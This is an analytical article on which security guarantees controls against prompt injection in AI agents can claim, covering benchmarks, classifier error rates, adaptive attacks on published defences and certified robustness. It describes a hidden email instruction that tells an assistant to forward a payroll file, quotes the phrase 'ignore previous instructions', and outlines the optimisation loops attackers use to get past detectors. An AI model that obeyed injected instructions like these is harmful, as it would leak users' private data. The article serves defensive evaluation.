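# Provable and probabilistic guarantees in AI system security: what a control can claim and how to label it

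## Controls, attack classes and the kinds of claim made for them

AI security is the branch of computer security that deals with attacks on systems built around machine-learning models. Much of its current work concerns large language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting how a given text continues, and agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them search files, send messages or move money. Developers protect these systems with controls, which are safeguards meant to prevent, limit or detect attacks. Controls vary widely. Some are classifiers trained on examples to flag hostile text, some are fixed rules about where data may go, and some are ordinary code that engineers have proved a theorem about. Their makers use the same words to describe them, such as "provable", "guaranteed" and "deterministic", but the same word often means different things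 for different controls.

### A hostile email

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that a model reads for its user. For example, a user might ask an assistant that can read and send email on their behalf to summarize the morning's mail. One message comes from an attacker and contains an instruction, perhaps in white text on a white background, to find the latest payroll file and forward it to an outside address. The assistant's software joins the user's request and the messages into one input. If the model treats the attacker's instruction as a request and calls the send tool, private data leaves the mailbox while the user sees an ordinary summary.

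Attackers already use such emails. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* described research from October 2026 in which the security company Barracuda found phishing messages aimed at both a person and that person's AI assistant. In one example, an invoice email contained a hidden block with instructions for the summarising model to add a fake priority action that changed a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how common the campaign was.

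An attack class is the set of all attacks that share a stated cause or effect, including those nobody has tried yet. For the email assistant, one could define a class by its effect, such as every email that makes the assistant send private data to someone the user did not choose. One could also define a class by its cause, such as every outsider's text that the model treats as an instruction. The two classes overlap, but an injected instruction may only slant a summary, and data can leak with no attacker at all. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an agent answering a backlog of mail that reads a colleague's preview of the quarterly sales and puts the numbers in a reply to someone not cleared to see them. A control that blocks one class may not block the other, so a claim to have "eliminated" something has to name the class.

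A claim about a control also needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can observe. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) sets out the threat model now usual for agents. The attacker controls the content of at least one untrusted channel (here, the inbox) and knows the system's design, including its defences, but controls neither the model's weights nor the code that enforces the rules. The attacker is also adaptive, changing the attack to suit the control. What the attacker can observe can matter more than expected. Microsoft pointed out in a July 2025 account of its own defences that if an outsider can see whether the assistant made a certain tool call, an injected instruction can leak one bit of private data by making the call depend on that bit, without sending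 the data itself.

Controls for the assistant can go in two places. A guard, which inspects text and decides whether to block it, would sit between the inbox and the model and try to detect the hostile sentence. A monitor, which checks each action before it takes effect and can stop it, would sit between the model and the send tool. The monitor can check whether the payroll file may be sent to this address without having to detect an attack.

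### Measuring attacks with AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test suite for this kind of attack. It has four simulated environments: an office workspace (with email, calendar and cloud drive), a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. Each has user tasks ("How many appointments do I have today?") and injection tasks, which are attackers' goals ("Send the Facebook security code" to an outside address). Each pairing of a user task with an injection task in the same environment is one security case. The 2024 version had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, 240 of them in the workspace. According to *SecOPD* (2026), version 1.2.1 has 949 cases, and the whole increase is in the workspace, which now has 560. *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a US government fork of the suite, introduced workspace tasks about stealing data in bulk, which were later added to *AgentDojo*.

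The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal in a given test. In AgentDojo it is the fraction of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met, and ordinary code checks this by inspecting the state of the mailbox or bank account after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They also count how many user tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack, since an assistant that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

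One of their early experiments shows how such a rate depends on the benchmark's tasks. Their tool filter has the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside data. If the user asks for a summary, the model has only the reading tool, so a hostile email finds no send tool to abuse. In 2024 this brought the attack success rate on GPT-4o down to 7.5%. But in 17% of the cases, the tools that the user's task requires are also enough for the attack. If the user asks the assistant to reply to somebody, for example, the send tool is available and the filter doesn't help. The benchmark does not measure what fraction of real requests are like this.

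The attack success rate also depends on the model and the attack as much as on the control. When Narisetty and colleagues ran part of the workspace suite on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with no control in place, no attack succeeded. In the run they traced, the hidden instruction reached the model, which ignored it and answered the question about the calendar. Any control tested there would have shown a 0% attack success rate. *AutoDojo* (2026) found much the same with a better model: AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeds 0.3% of the time on an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5. AutoDojo's own attacks, which adapt to the defence, raised the success rate against PIGuard, a filter for injected text, from 0.0% to 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini.

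### What eliminating a class looks like

SQL injection is a clear example, from ordinary software, of a class of attack that a design choice removes. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a web page asks for a customer's name, and the program builds its command by pasting the visitor's input between two quotation marks: fetch the balance where the user name is '...'. A visitor can type SQL instead of a name. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* gives the example `tom' or '1'='1`. The quotation mark after "tom" closes the name early, and the rest becomes part of the command. The condition is now "the name is tom, or 1 equals 1", which is true of every row, so the database returns every balance.

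A parameterised query changes the order of events:

1. The program gives the database the command with a placeholder where the name belongs: `SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?`.
2. The database parses the command, which fixes its structure: one table, one condition.
3. The visitor's text arrives and fills the placeholder as a plain value.

The database then looks for a customer whose name is literally `tom' or '1'='1` and finds nobody. No input can change the query's structure, because the database parses the query before it receives the input. This is a guarantee, a statement that holds for every case in a stated set, given stated assumptions. The set here is every text anyone could type, and the chief assumption is that the database software handles placeholders correctly. The guarantee does not require a description of what hostile strings look like. OWASP, a non-profit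 organisation for software security, strongly discourages the alternative of "escaping" dangerous characters in the input, and warns that escaping cannot be guaranteed to prevent every injection.

Parameterised queries eliminate only the class of attack in which input becomes a command. A placeholder cannot stand for a table name, a column name or a sort order, so programs that let users choose those need another defence. If the program never checks whose account a visitor may see, the visitor can also type another customer's name, and the query will run as designed and return that customer's balance.

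David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that the email assistant could not have the same protection against prompt injection that a database can have against SQL injection. A database engine treats instructions and data as different things, whereas a language model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from a single sequence that contains both the user's request and the attacker's email. Narisetty and colleagues attribute the difference to grammar. SQL's grammar lets a parser tell code from values, but natural language has no grammar that marks a sentence as "to be obeyed" or "to be summarised", and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they occur.

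Developers can add the missing marks, as Microsoft's Spotlighting does. It puts delimiters around the outside text, inserts a special character between all its words, or encodes the whole text, and it tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way. David C accepts that such techniques make attacks harder. But the rule about the marks is another instruction in the same sequence, and whether the model follows it depends on what it learned, so the email never becomes inert as the database value does.

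He therefore expects that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He recommends that designers treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone without its privileges can trick into misusing them, and limit what it can do. Limiting the model's actions leaves room for guarantees because a call to the send tool, unlike the email, has a grammar, with a recipient field and a body that ordinary code can check.

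### "Probabilistic" and "deterministic"

Microsoft's 2025 account divides defences into probabilistic and deterministic ones. A probabilistic defence can make an attack less likely but may not catch every instance, because there is randomness in the system. Microsoft's example is a language model picking its next token. A deterministic defence rests on design choices that "can guarantee that a particular attack will not succeed", even if other parts of the system are probabilistic.

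Microsoft classes its system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), Spotlighting, and Prompt Shields (a classifier trained on known injection techniques) as probabilistic. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* adds plan drift detection, which watches a multi-step task for departures from its purpose, and notes that probabilistic defences may also block legitimate actions. Microsoft's deterministic controls are fine-grained permissions, information-flow control (which labels data by source and secrecy and allows or refuses actions according to the labels), and blocks on known routes for stealing data. One such route is an image link whose web address contains the stolen text, which the user's browser sends to the attacker when it fetches the image. Microsoft's account applies neither label to user approval before a message is sent. It is hard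 to say which would fit, since *Information-flow control* concedes that constant approvals erode people's vigilance.

The sorting is reasonable, but the definitions explain it badly. A classifier with fixed weights computes its score deterministically, and it misses an attack because the attack does not resemble what it learned to flag, not because of randomness. The wording is even less accurate in Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which describes both defensive system prompts and hand-written allowlists as non-deterministic. An allowlist is a lookup in a fixed list, which is deterministic. The intended point is evidently that an allowlist guarantees nothing about injection, which may well be true. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) likewise classes injection detectors as "probabilistic defenses" but then criticizes them for being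 heuristic, which is more accurate.

A control may behave randomly, so that the same email might pass today and fail tomorrow. Whether it does is a separate question from whether anyone has proved anything about it, and for which cases, as four controls show.

| Control | Does it behave randomly? | What is proved about it |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | No | Nothing about injection as a class |
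| Classifier run without randomness | No | Nothing about injection as a class |
| Randomly smoothed classifier | Yes | The majority verdict survives every change up to a stated size |
| Parameterised query | No | No input value can change the command's structure |

A keyword filter that blocks every email containing "ignore previous instructions" is deterministic, and it provably stops every email with that exact phrase. An attacker can still get past it by rewording the instruction, and David C notes that there are infinitely many ways to do so. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a similar limit for blacklists of programs. It calls a guardrail sound for a dangerous set of programs if it blocks every member, and complete if it blocks only members. It proves that no finite blacklist is sound when the set is defined by a non-trivial fact about the programs'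 behaviour, because such a set is infinite. The theorem does not apply directly to a phrase filter, because a single phrase can block infinitely many emails.

Removing the randomness from a learned system helps just as little. Narisetty and colleagues ran their agent at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token, and without a defence the injections still succeeded an average of 25.8% of the time. If anything, repeatability helps the attacker, who can reuse an email that has worked once. Putting a threshold on a classifier's score does not change the classifier's place in the table, because the threshold only sets which scores count as hostile.

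The randomly smoothed classifier is unusual because its randomness makes the proof possible. For a 200-word email, the control makes many copies, each keeping 10 words chosen at random with the rest blanked out, then classifies every copy and returns the majority verdict. If an attacker replaces any five words, about 77% of all possible copies contain none of those five, so the verdicts on them cannot change. The attacker can therefore change at most 23% of the votes, and a verdict that began with 73% of them keeps its majority whichever five words he picks. The proof does not depend on understanding the classifier. However, the control classifies only a sample of the possible copies, so the result has a small stated chance of error. The guarantee is that the verdict stays the same, not that it is right, and it does not cover an attacker who writes all 200 words himself.

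### Three forms of claim

Claims about controls come in three forms, and each needs its own kind of support.

Only a proof can support a claim about **all cases**, such as "no value typed into this field can change the command", and the proof's assumptions are part of the claim. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that a deterministic gate in front of an agent's tools can enforce certain safety policies exactly, but only relative to fixed facts that the gate takes as given. If the email assistant's gate receives a wrong answer to "is this file private?", it will enforce the policy exactly and still let the payroll file out.

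**With at least a stated probability.** Anyone making such a claim has to state what is random. In the smoothed classifier it is the control's own sampling, which the attacker cannot influence. In other methods it is the choice of cases. Ray discusses conformal calibration, which uses a sample of past cases to set a threshold so that the average error on new cases stays below a chosen level. The guarantee holds for finite samples, provided that new cases come from the same source as the past ones. A guarantee calibrated only on harmless mail does not extend to an attacker who rewrites his message to score well. A control can also meet the error bound by blocking everything.

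**In k of n trials.** A claim of this form reports what happened in a test. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes how researchers hardened the same small model against two different collections of attacks, then ran fresh attacks on both versions. At worst, the attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against one version and 11 of 40 against the other. The researchers had picked those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so 19 of 40 does not estimate how often ordinary mail would hijack the agent. The result also depends on the number of tries. Ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against agents hardened by the researchers' own method, but attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the same 40 tasks.

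The success rate for repeated attacks can't be calculated from the rate for a single attempt. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments: attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time. Some targets evidently resist attacks far better than others, and only a test with many attempts can show this.

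Zero successes are easiest to misread when there were few trials. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark in which language models attack other models over several turns, bases most of its results for leading models on five contests each, and warns against treating zero successes as a robustness guarantee. An attack that works 45% of the time would still fail in all five contests about one time in twenty. More trials narrow the range of plausible success rates, but only for cases drawn the way the test drew them, and someone writing a hostile email can choose a case unlike any in the test. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) argues that a claim that a deception detector covers unanticipated forms of deception needs support beyond the detector's observed successes.

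## Learned classifiers: what a threshold can and cannot show

Most guards against prompt injection are learned classifiers, and the claims their makers can make about them nearly always take the form "in k of n trials". To build one, a developer trains a model, usually a small one, to tell hostile messages from harmless ones using labelled examples. The model gives each new message a score between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the message resembles the hostile examples. The developer also picks a threshold, say 0.8, and the guard blocks any message that scores at or above it and lets the rest through to the assistant.

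### Misses and false alarms

The guard can pass a hostile email (a miss) or block a harmless one (a false alarm), and lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. No threshold separates hostile mail from harmless mail, because their scores overlap. A security newsletter that quotes an injection as a warning might score 0.9, while an attacker's email that reads like a notice from the accounts department might score 0.3. A threshold of 0.25 would stop this attacker but also block the newsletter and a good deal of ordinary mail, and a threshold of 0 would stop every attack only by blocking all mail.

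A miss rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Users notice false alarms every day but rarely notice misses, so there is steady pressure to accept a few more misses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed its browser safeguards in this direction in early 2026. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic's published report on the model's tests), the new safeguards had a false-alarm rate 15 times lower on real traffic but let slightly more attacks through. In a test with 389 scenarios, attacks succeeded in 3 scenarios instead of 1 with Opus 4.6, and in 6 instead of 4 with the older Opus 4.5. Differences that small could be chance, and the exchange may well have been a good one, but the attack figures alone are not enough to judge it.

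### When attacks are rare

A guard that most people would call 99% accurate can still raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that one message in 10,000 is hostile, and that the guard blocks 99% of hostile messages and 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million messages, it blocks 99 of the 100 hostile ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so about 9% of the messages it blocks are hostile.

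The table shows the same million messages at four thresholds. The second row repeats the example above, and the error rates in the other rows are invented for illustration.

| Threshold | Hostile messages caught | Hostile messages missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99.9 of 100 | 0.1 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| Low | 99 of 100 | 1 | about 1,000 | 9% |
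| High | 90 of 100 | 10 | about 100 | 47% |
| Very high | 50 of 100 | 50 | about 10 | 83% |

The best row depends on what happens after an alarm. If the guard only triggers a check by a second, slower model, 10,000 false alarms may be acceptable. If a person has to review every alarm, they will probably stop reading carefully long before they reach the hundredth real attack.

Test sets usually hide this problem because they contain a much higher proportion of attacks than real mail does. On a test set of 1,000 hostile and 1,000 harmless messages, the same guard would catch 990 attacks and raise one false alarm, so 99.9% of its alarms would be real. The guard's score is misleading for the same reason. If the developer trained the guard on equal numbers of hostile and harmless messages, a score of 0.99 may well mean that 99 in 100 training messages with that score were hostile. In an inbox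 where one message in 10,000 is hostile, a message with the same score has about a 1% chance of being hostile.

### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose a developer runs 300 attacks against the guard and it stops them all. Even if the test is perfectly representative, this result supports a much weaker claim than that the guard eliminates the attack.

If the true success rate of attacks is p, the chance that 300 independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)^300. That chance is about 5% when p is 1%, and higher when p is lower. So if none of the 300 attacks succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1% with 95% confidence. For n attacks with no successes, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n once n is more than about 30. A developer who wants to show that fewer than one attack in 10,000 succeeds needs about 30,000 trials with no successes.

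The upper bound on the attack success rate also depends on what counts as a trial. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports a test of agents that use a web browser, with 129 scenarios and ten attack attempts in each. Anthropic ran it with "auto mode" on, which combines probes (small detectors that inspect incoming content for injected instructions) with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. No attack succeeded. Counting scenarios as trials gives a bound of 2.3%. Counting all 1,290 attempts would give 0.23%, but attempts on the same scenario are not independent.

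Even that overstates the evidence about auto mode. With the safeguards off, the model resisted attacks in 118 of the 129 scenarios, so auto mode had something to stop in only about 11, and 0 failures in 11 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 24%. The results for Claude Mythos 5, which attacks hijacked much more often in this test, are more informative. Attacks broke 71 scenarios without safeguards and none with auto mode, which lowers the bound to about 4%. This is good evidence that auto mode helps a lot, but it is still far from showing that attacks never get past it.

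### When the attacker chooses the inputs

The bound holds only for inputs drawn the way the test drew them. If a factory tests 300 lightbulbs from a batch and finds none faulty, the bound applies to the next bulb because it comes from the same batch. But an attacker writes an email, sees what happens, and writes a better one based on the result. In the browser test, the attacks came from professional red-teamers (people a developer pays to attack its own system). According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, they developed these attacks against an earlier model, Opus 4.7. Nobody in that test was trying to get past Opus 5 and auto mode in particular.

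Tests of Claude Opus 4.5 show how much this can matter. In November 2025, Anthropic's system card for the model reported a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen. Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan that refines its attacks as it goes, had 200 attempts at each of 14 test cases. When the model could reason at length before acting, no attack succeeded, even without additional safeguards. With only 14 cases, that result was still consistent with a success rate of up to 19% of cases. Anthropic then worked with Gray Swan on a stronger attacker, which succeeded against the same model and setting on 28.0% of single attempts and broke 78.6% of cases (11 of 14) within 200. The stronger test used simplified scenarios in which the agent always came across the injection, and Anthropic expects lower rates in real use. But the later rate could not have been predicted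 from the earlier result, and a larger sample of the old attacks would not have helped.

The broadest evidence on this point is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions. They attacked 12 published defences with methods fitted to each one. Most of these defences were originally published with attack success rates near zero. Some target prompt injection, and others target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model produce something its developer forbids.

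The automated attacks all ran the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores how well each one works against the defended system, keeps the best and uses them to propose the next batch. The study used four kinds of attacker:

- Gradient-based attackers use the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes to the text would help most. The researchers found these unreliable for language models.
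- Reinforcement-learning attackers are language models whose weights change after each round according to how well their suggestions worked.
- Search-based attackers keep a pool of attacks and have a language model produce variations on the best ones.
- Human attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants.

The researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence, rather than running every attack on every defence. They put no tight limit on computing power, since they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. They also checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out any that had only exploited flaws in the scoring.

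For four of the defences, the earlier result and the new one can stand side by side.

| Defence | What it does | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text according to where it came from | As low as 1% succeed | Over 95% succeed |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% succeed | Over 95% succeed |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on sample attacks | 2% succeed | 96% succeed |
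| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Almost none missed | Every attack tested got through |

Most of the other defences did no better. Against RPO, which adds an optimised defensive prompt, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%. Two more defences that train the model on sample attacks, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, failed in every case tested. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's and flags any action that appears in both runs. It relies on the attacker not knowing about the dummy request. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it works.

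Four of the 12 were learned classifiers separate from the model. The search attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor. It succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard, far above the 28.0% that *AutoDojo* reported with a different attack and a different model behind the filter. A success rate against PIGuard is hard to interpret without a description of the attacker.

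VentureBeat describes a test by Meta in which PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck, a second model that audits the agent, together cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. This is compatible with the less favourable results from Nasr and colleagues, because Meta tested the pair against a public set of attacks, while Nasr and colleagues tested the classifier against an attacker who was optimising against it. Only the second test is evidence of how the guard performs against someone trying to get past it.

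The study is harsh on classifiers in one respect, because the search attacker could see the detector's confidence score as well as its verdict, and so could tell when a failed attempt came close. A company that runs its guard on its own servers need not reveal the score. Access to the score can't fully explain the detectors' failures, though, because human attackers also got through, with 123 successful injections even under the strictest setting. On a selected set of scenarios, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants 100%. The human figure is the share of scenarios that anyone in a large crowd managed to break, which is arguably the right measure for a system that anyone on the internet can write to.

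Nasr and colleagues also found out why the detectors fail. Many of the successful attacks read like ordinary workplace requests, so a detector could have flagged them only by also flagging many harmless messages, and the detectors already had more false alarms than the other defences. The attacker writes an email that scores in the range where hostile and harmless mail overlap, and no threshold separates the two well there.

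### A claim about every input

Even a very low attack success rate does not show that a class of attacks has been eliminated, because the rate is an average and elimination is a claim about every member of the class. Suppose the writer of a hostile 200-word email has just three natural choices at each word. That makes about 10^95 possible versions. If a guard missed only one in a trillion of them, a far lower rate than any test could demonstrate, about 10^83 working attacks would remain, and the attacker needs only one. A low rate does still make a working attack harder to find.

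To eliminate the class, the developer would have to set the threshold below the lowest score any hostile message can get. Testing reveals only the lowest score among the messages tested. Proofs like the one for the randomly smoothed classifier start from a given input, and none covers "all hostile emails", because nobody has defined that set precisely enough to prove anything about it.

Better training would not remove some errors, because whether a message is hostile often depends on something outside its text. "Please send the March figures to the new accountant" is harmless from the finance director and hostile from an outsider. A classifier that reads only the text gives both messages the same score, so any threshold misclassifies one of them. Giving the classifier more context, such as a check on the sender, helps in this example, but any guarantee then comes from that check and not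 from the score.

### Repeated attempts

Most attackers can try repeatedly, which raises a small chance of success. The figures already quoted for Claude Opus 4.5 (4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% at one, ten and a hundred attempts) come from a bar chart in Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (2025) lists the chart's values, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the same three.

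Narisetty and colleagues mistakenly attribute these figures to tests in coding environments. In Anthropic's system card, the results at one, ten and a hundred attempts come from a different test, Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. Its attacks come from a public arena where thousands of people try to break AI models, and Gray Swan kept those that worked on several models. In the coding tests, according to the system card, attacks on the same model succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200 when the model could reason at length.

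The 63.0% figure is probably also too high for the hostile email. The benchmark includes both attacks by the user and instructions hidden in outside content, and the chart most likely combines them. Anthropic later corrected some grading errors and published results for hidden instructions alone, where the figure for Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning was 16.5% at a hundred attempts. The 16.5% figure is more relevant to a company deciding whether to let an assistant read its mail.

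If each attempt succeeded independently with probability 4.7%, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time, but the measured rate is 63%. The gap is much smaller at ten attempts, where independence predicts 38% (1 − 0.953^10) and the measured rate is 34%.

A simple model in which some targets are much harder than others fits both values. If each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success against 63% of targets and no chance against the other 37%, the average success rate is 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred, almost exactly as measured. But if each attempt against the harder 37% instead has a one in 10,000 chance of success, the rate at a hundred attempts rises by less than half a percentage point, which no test of this size could detect. At ten thousand attempts, the rate would be about 86% instead of 63%. The success rate therefore has to be measured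 up to the number of attempts an attacker can make, which can be very large if the attack is automated.

Newer models have much lower attack success rates, but the measured results still differ from what independent attempts would predict. Anthropic has retired the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its models had come close to the best possible score. The replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, builds on a public competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In that competition, 464 participants made more than 240,000 attempts, and success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models. The table compares the measured results with what independent attempts at the same average success rate would give. All the models in the table could reason at length before acting, and the Claude models had no extra safeguards.

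| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts, measured | Several attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Agent Red Teaming | 4.7% | 63.0% (100 attempts) | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, coding | 2.34% | 60.0% (200 attempts) | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 57.5% (200 attempts) | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 32.5% (200 attempts) | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Indirect Prompt Injection | 3.1% | 20.0% (15 attempts) | 38% |
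| Claude Opus 5, Indirect Prompt Injection | 0.2% | 2.0% (15 attempts) | 3% |

The two older coding results show the risk of ranking systems by their attack success rate at one attempt. A single attack was three times as likely to work on Opus 4.8 as on Opus 4.7, yet with 200 attempts the attacker broke 23 of 40 scenarios on Opus 4.8 and 24 on Opus 4.7. On these numbers, Opus 4.7 is preferable against a few opportunistic attacks, but neither model is preferable against a persistent attacker.

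The coding result for Opus 5 also shows that the same data can give very different impressions. Fewer than six attempts in a thousand succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Reporting only the first figure could make the result look more reassuring.

### What classifiers are good for

Classifiers can still be useful. Their supporters can reply that security rarely depends on a single perfect barrier, that most attackers are not research teams with unlimited computing power, and that a guard is worth having if it stops most attacks and makes the rest require substantial resources. This seems right to me in practice, and Nasr and colleagues accept much of it. They call detectors a useful but limited component that can block unsophisticated attacks. Their study did not try to measure the resources attackers need, so it cannot show that attackers need few.

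The measured benefits vary widely with the setting. In its account of its browser defences, Anthropic reported that improved safeguards cut an adaptive attacker's success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. In the coding test of Opus 5, switching on the probes reduced broken scenarios from 13 to 4 out of 40. When Opus 4.8 operated a computer through its screen, safeguards lowered the success rate of a single attempt only from 7.14% to 5.11%, and given 200 attempts, the attacker broke 8 of 14 cases with safeguards and 7 without. Anthropic traced the extra case to a single success in 200 attempts, so the safeguards made no detectable difference, for better or worse, against an attacker who kept trying.

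A lower success rate per attempt also means more work for the attacker. In the coding test of Opus 4.8, safeguards cut the rate from 7.03% to 2.09%, so an attacker needs about 48 attempts per success on average instead of 14. Against a system in use, many of those extra attempts set off an alarm, and Anthropic points out that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. Repeated alarms also ease the base-rate problem, because forty alarms from the same sender in an afternoon are probably not false, even though a single alarm probably is.

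The same classifier with the same threshold can be a serious obstacle in one deployment and a minor one in another, depending on whether the attacker has to practise on the live system. Anyone can download some of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues broke, so an attacker can run one on his own machine, test thousands of emails against it without alerting the defender, and send only the one that works. An attacker facing a private classifier that returns only "blocked" has a much harder time.

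Developers often answer that they use several layers. Anthropic says that auto mode's probes and action classifier fail independently because the probes inspect incoming content and the classifier inspects outgoing actions. If each missed 1% of attacks and the misses were independent, only one attack in 10,000 would pass both. But independence has to be tested, and the table above shows how wrong that assumption can be for repeated attempts. An injection that looks like routine office work may produce an action that also looks routine. Nasr and colleagues got past the detectors they tested, even in combination. Multiplying the two miss rates is therefore unsafe, and the pair needs to be tested together.

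Anthropic's claim for its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against jailbreaks, is limited to what the tests measured. Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content (the "constitution"), used a language model to generate training examples from it, and trained one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The 2025 paper, *Constitutional Classifiers*, targets universal jailbreaks and does not claim to stop all jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most of a set list of forbidden questions. Red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on an early version without finding one.

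That early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built another. On a set of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, the success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation needed to run the model rose by 23.7%. Anthropic then put a version online in February 2025 and invited the public to attack it. Within about a week, four participants had got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The clean result from the 3,000 hours applies only to the earlier, stricter system and the smaller group of people who attacked it.

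The 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, changes the trade-off between missed attacks and mistaken refusals by using two stages. The first stage, which needs little computing, reads the model's internal activity and screens every exchange. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier that reads the question and the answer together. The first stage can use a very low threshold because a false alarm there adds some computing time but doesn't itself cause a refusal. Anthropic reports that the system refuses 0.05% of real traffic, or about 500 exchanges per million. If only one exchange in 10,000 is an attack, at least 400 of those refusals are mistakes. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's, but testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

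## Robustness certificates for learned models

Some learned models have proofs as well as test results. The usual proof is a robustness certificate, a computed bound showing that a model's decision stays the same for every input change in a stated set. The method comes from image recognition, where an attacker can make a classifier mislabel an image by adding a pattern too faint for people to notice. Researchers proposed many training methods to remove this weakness, but stronger attacks defeated most of them. A certificate avoids this problem because it covers every change in the set, however the attacker finds it.

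### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify very large classifiers because it needs only their answers, not their inner workings. Earlier researchers had proposed it with looser bounds, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best bound possible. For an image, the method has five steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
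2. Run the classifier on every copy and count the votes for each label.
3. Return the label with the most votes. The classifier and the vote together make up the "smoothed classifier".
4. From the votes, calculate p_A, a lower bound on the winning label's share among all possible noisy copies, and p_B, an upper bound on the runner-up's share.
5. Compute the radius r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

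The function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, 99% of a bell curve lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its middle, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. No change to the image smaller than 1.16 can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A change of size 1.0 could turn one pixel from black to white, or shift 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

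When an attacker moves the image, its noisy copies move with it. If the move is small compared with σ, the old and new distributions of copies overlap heavily, so the vote shares cannot change much. For the proof, Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose votes fastest while still giving the winning label 99% of the original vote. That classifier separates the two labels with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. The boundary lies 2.33 standard deviations from the original image, which is a distance of 1.16 when σ is 0.5. A move of 1.16 centres the copies on the boundary and splits the vote evenly, and any smaller move leaves the majority intact. Every other classifier with the same vote shares withstands moves at least as large.

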